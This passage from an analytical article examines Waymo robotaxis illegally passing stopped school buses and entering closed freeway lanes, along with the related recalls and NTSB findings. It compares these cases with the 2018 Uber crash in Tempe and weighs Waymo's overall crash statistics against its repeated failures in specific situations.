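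The change in the rate is unknown because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The public figures from Austin don't show that most incidents came after the fix. At least 14 of the 24 violations known by mid-January happened before Waymo's letter of November 5. NHTSA must therefore have included later incidents or ones from other places, or left out some early ones. In November 2026, Reuters still gave 19 violations for Austin, the district's figure from a year earlier, and six for Atlanta.

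Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no school bus citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) adds in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and supports further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

If the reply is accurate, it is better evidence of progress than anything from the first winter. Austin had roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. By the rule of three from SMIRK's safety case, 20 weeks without a citation suggest a rate below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. This assumes that Waymo's cars encountered as many buses as before and that the district's cameras caught violations equally well. Citations also miss some incidents, including the first one Waymo found.

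### Three possible causes

| Possible cause | Evidence | What more training data could do |
|---|---|---|
| The software gave priority to getting out of the bus's way | Waymo's recall report | Improve the prediction that triggered the behaviour, but not change the priority |
| The software didn't recognise the bus or its signals | Cars that didn't slow down, and a car's question to a remote worker | Help directly |
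| A remote worker gave a wrong answer | The NTSB's preliminary account | Make such questions less frequent |

#### Getting out of the way

Waymo designed its cars not to hold up certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had existed for some time before the August release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on because its software classified it as blocking the bus.

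On this account, the car detected the bus and yielded to it, so perception worked and another 10,000 labelled pictures of school buses would probably not have helped. Recordings of whole encounters might have improved the prediction, since they show that a bus with its stop arm out stays where it is. Waymo chose a more direct remedy and made staying stopped for a signalling school bus the car's first priority.

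The recall report also shows that a change in one part of the software can expose a problem in another. Replaying a fixed set of school bus encounters in simulation before every release might have caught this problem. The encounters need to be complete, because a test that ended when the car stopped would have counted these failures as successes.

#### Not recognising the signals

Phil Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation doesn't match all of the videos. He notes that many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. At least one stopped only when it was almost past the bus. Hafezizadeh likewise said that some cars treated the bus like a stop sign, while others didn't stop before reaching it.

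A car that never slows may have failed to recognise the bus, the lights or the stop arm, recognised them too late, or recognised them and planned badly. Video from outside the car can't show which of these happened, but Waymo's internal logs could. The company's interest in light patterns suggests that it saw room to improve perception. Besides the change in priorities, its November update included "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses.

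If perception was at fault, targeted data is a sensible remedy. Developers would need short sequences as well as single images, because a single image can capture flashing lights between flashes. They would also need examples of buses with their lights off, or the model might learn that every yellow bus is signalling.

#### A wrong answer from Michigan

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident with a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, in clear weather and daylight. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

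Three cars then passed in the lane next to the bus, between it and the Waymo car. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, the worker answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

More training data might have raised the perception model's confidence enough that the worker's input wasn't needed, but it could not have corrected the worker's answer. Better video, clearer instructions or a second opinion might have led to a correct answer, depending on why the worker got it wrong, which the NTSB has not yet explained.

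The software could also have kept the car where it was despite the answer. If p is the probability that the bus is signalling, waiting is the better choice whenever

p × C_pass > (1 − p) × C_wait,

where C_pass is the expected cost of passing a signalling bus and C_wait the cost of waiting for no reason. If passing is 1,000 times as costly, the car should wait whenever p is above about 0.1%. Suppose that the software puts p at 50% and that the worker is right 99% of the time. After a "No", p is still 1%, ten times the threshold. A car that followed this rule would have stayed.

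The question also resembles a request for a label in active learning. If a developer reused such answers as training labels without checking them, this one would have trained the model to classify a bus with both stop arms out as not signalling.

The NTSB is still investigating this incident and the similar ones in Austin, including one on January 14 with a bus on a special-needs route. It has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Until it is released, nobody outside Waymo can say how many of the violations each cause explains.

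### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways in 2026. On April 11 and 19, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. More pictures of cones and signs could help the software recognise construction zones, but would not necessarily correct the weight it gives to other hazards.

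| Recall | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Installed by November 17, 2025, and now under review by NHTSA |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Installed by June 29 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Still in development at the end of November |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Installed by November 6 |

When Waymo reported the June recall, it had no finished remedy either, as NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms. The company had restricted freeway driving as an interim measure. It began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed cars that might be in one.

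The cars still entered closed lanes afterwards. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

The 11 incidents in the six weeks after the update are hard to compare with the 13 in a similar period before it, because the distance driven on freeways may have changed and the incidents aren't independent. All the cars run much the same software, so one badly marked closure can mislead every car that passes it. This may be why seven cars made the same mistake in one day. For a developer, those seven recordings may be closer to one corner case than to seven.

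Construction zones were already one of the groups Waymo searched its logs for when it built WOD-E2E, so the problem is unlikely to have recurred because Waymo neglected them. The new closures may have looked different from those in the training data, or the cause may again be the car's priorities. Waymo has so far said only that the circumstances were unusual.

The second recall in November concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it came after a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. The software has to retain an instruction while the person who gave it is out of sight, so better detection in single images can't solve this problem.

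### The Uber crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 also combined weak perception with bad design. On the night of March 18, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB found in its 2019 report that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

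Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected the danger, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms.

Training on more examples of people with bicycles might have stabilized the classification and perhaps prevented the crash. But the software would still have discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed, so the same problem could have recurred with the next object that was hard to classify. Keeping those positions would have helped with all such objects, including those nobody had thought to add to the training data.

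The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its drivers. As in Austin, a person who was supposed to make up for the software's limits failed to do so.

### A low crash rate and a repeated failure

Waymo answers its critics mainly by citing its overall record. It says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In its statement on the Austin incidents, it also says they have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. These figures can be right even if the cars are worse than people at stopping for school buses.

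Suppose that human drivers have 1,000 serious crashes over a certain distance, two of them at stopped school buses. Over the same distance, robotaxis have 50, ten of them at stopped school buses. The robotaxis have 95% fewer serious crashes overall but five times as many at stopped school buses.

Most illegal passes also don't end in a crash, so they don't appear in crash statistics. If one pass in 1,000 injured a child, 1.5 passes a week would injure one child about every 18 school years. Waymo stresses that none of the school bus incidents involved a collision, but 24 passes without one are still compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per pass. In one case in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

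An average over past driving may not apply to new software either. Koopman points out that Waymo drove most of its more than 100 million miles with earlier versions. According to Waymo, the behaviour first appeared with the August 2025 release, so earlier driving could not have revealed it.

Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in every specific situation, not just on average. Waymo's Austin fleet of about 200 cars had 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, while Koopman puts the figure for the city's human drivers at around 1 in 100. About 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation.

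The comparison is rough. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's fleet at about 2,000 cars driving two million miles a week, or about 1,000 miles per car, which is about four times what a typical American drives. Adjusting for distance reduces the twelvefold gap to about threefold, which still favours human drivers. The right measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't include those rates.

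Koopman is less convincing when he counts the November update and the December recall as two failed repairs, because both refer to the same software. He also writes that Waymo claims only to have "invested" in outperforming human drivers around school buses. That fits the statement he quotes, but in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, goes further and says he is confident that Waymo is safer around school buses than human drivers.

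Koopman's most practical proposal, which needs no training data, was for Waymo to remove stopped school buses from its operational design domain until it could prove that it had solved the problem. Its cars could avoid scheduled bus stops at the relevant times or treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. The district's demand would have restricted Waymo more, since it covered over eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. Waymo did accept a similar restriction on freeways in May, when it limited driving there until it had found and addressed the causes.
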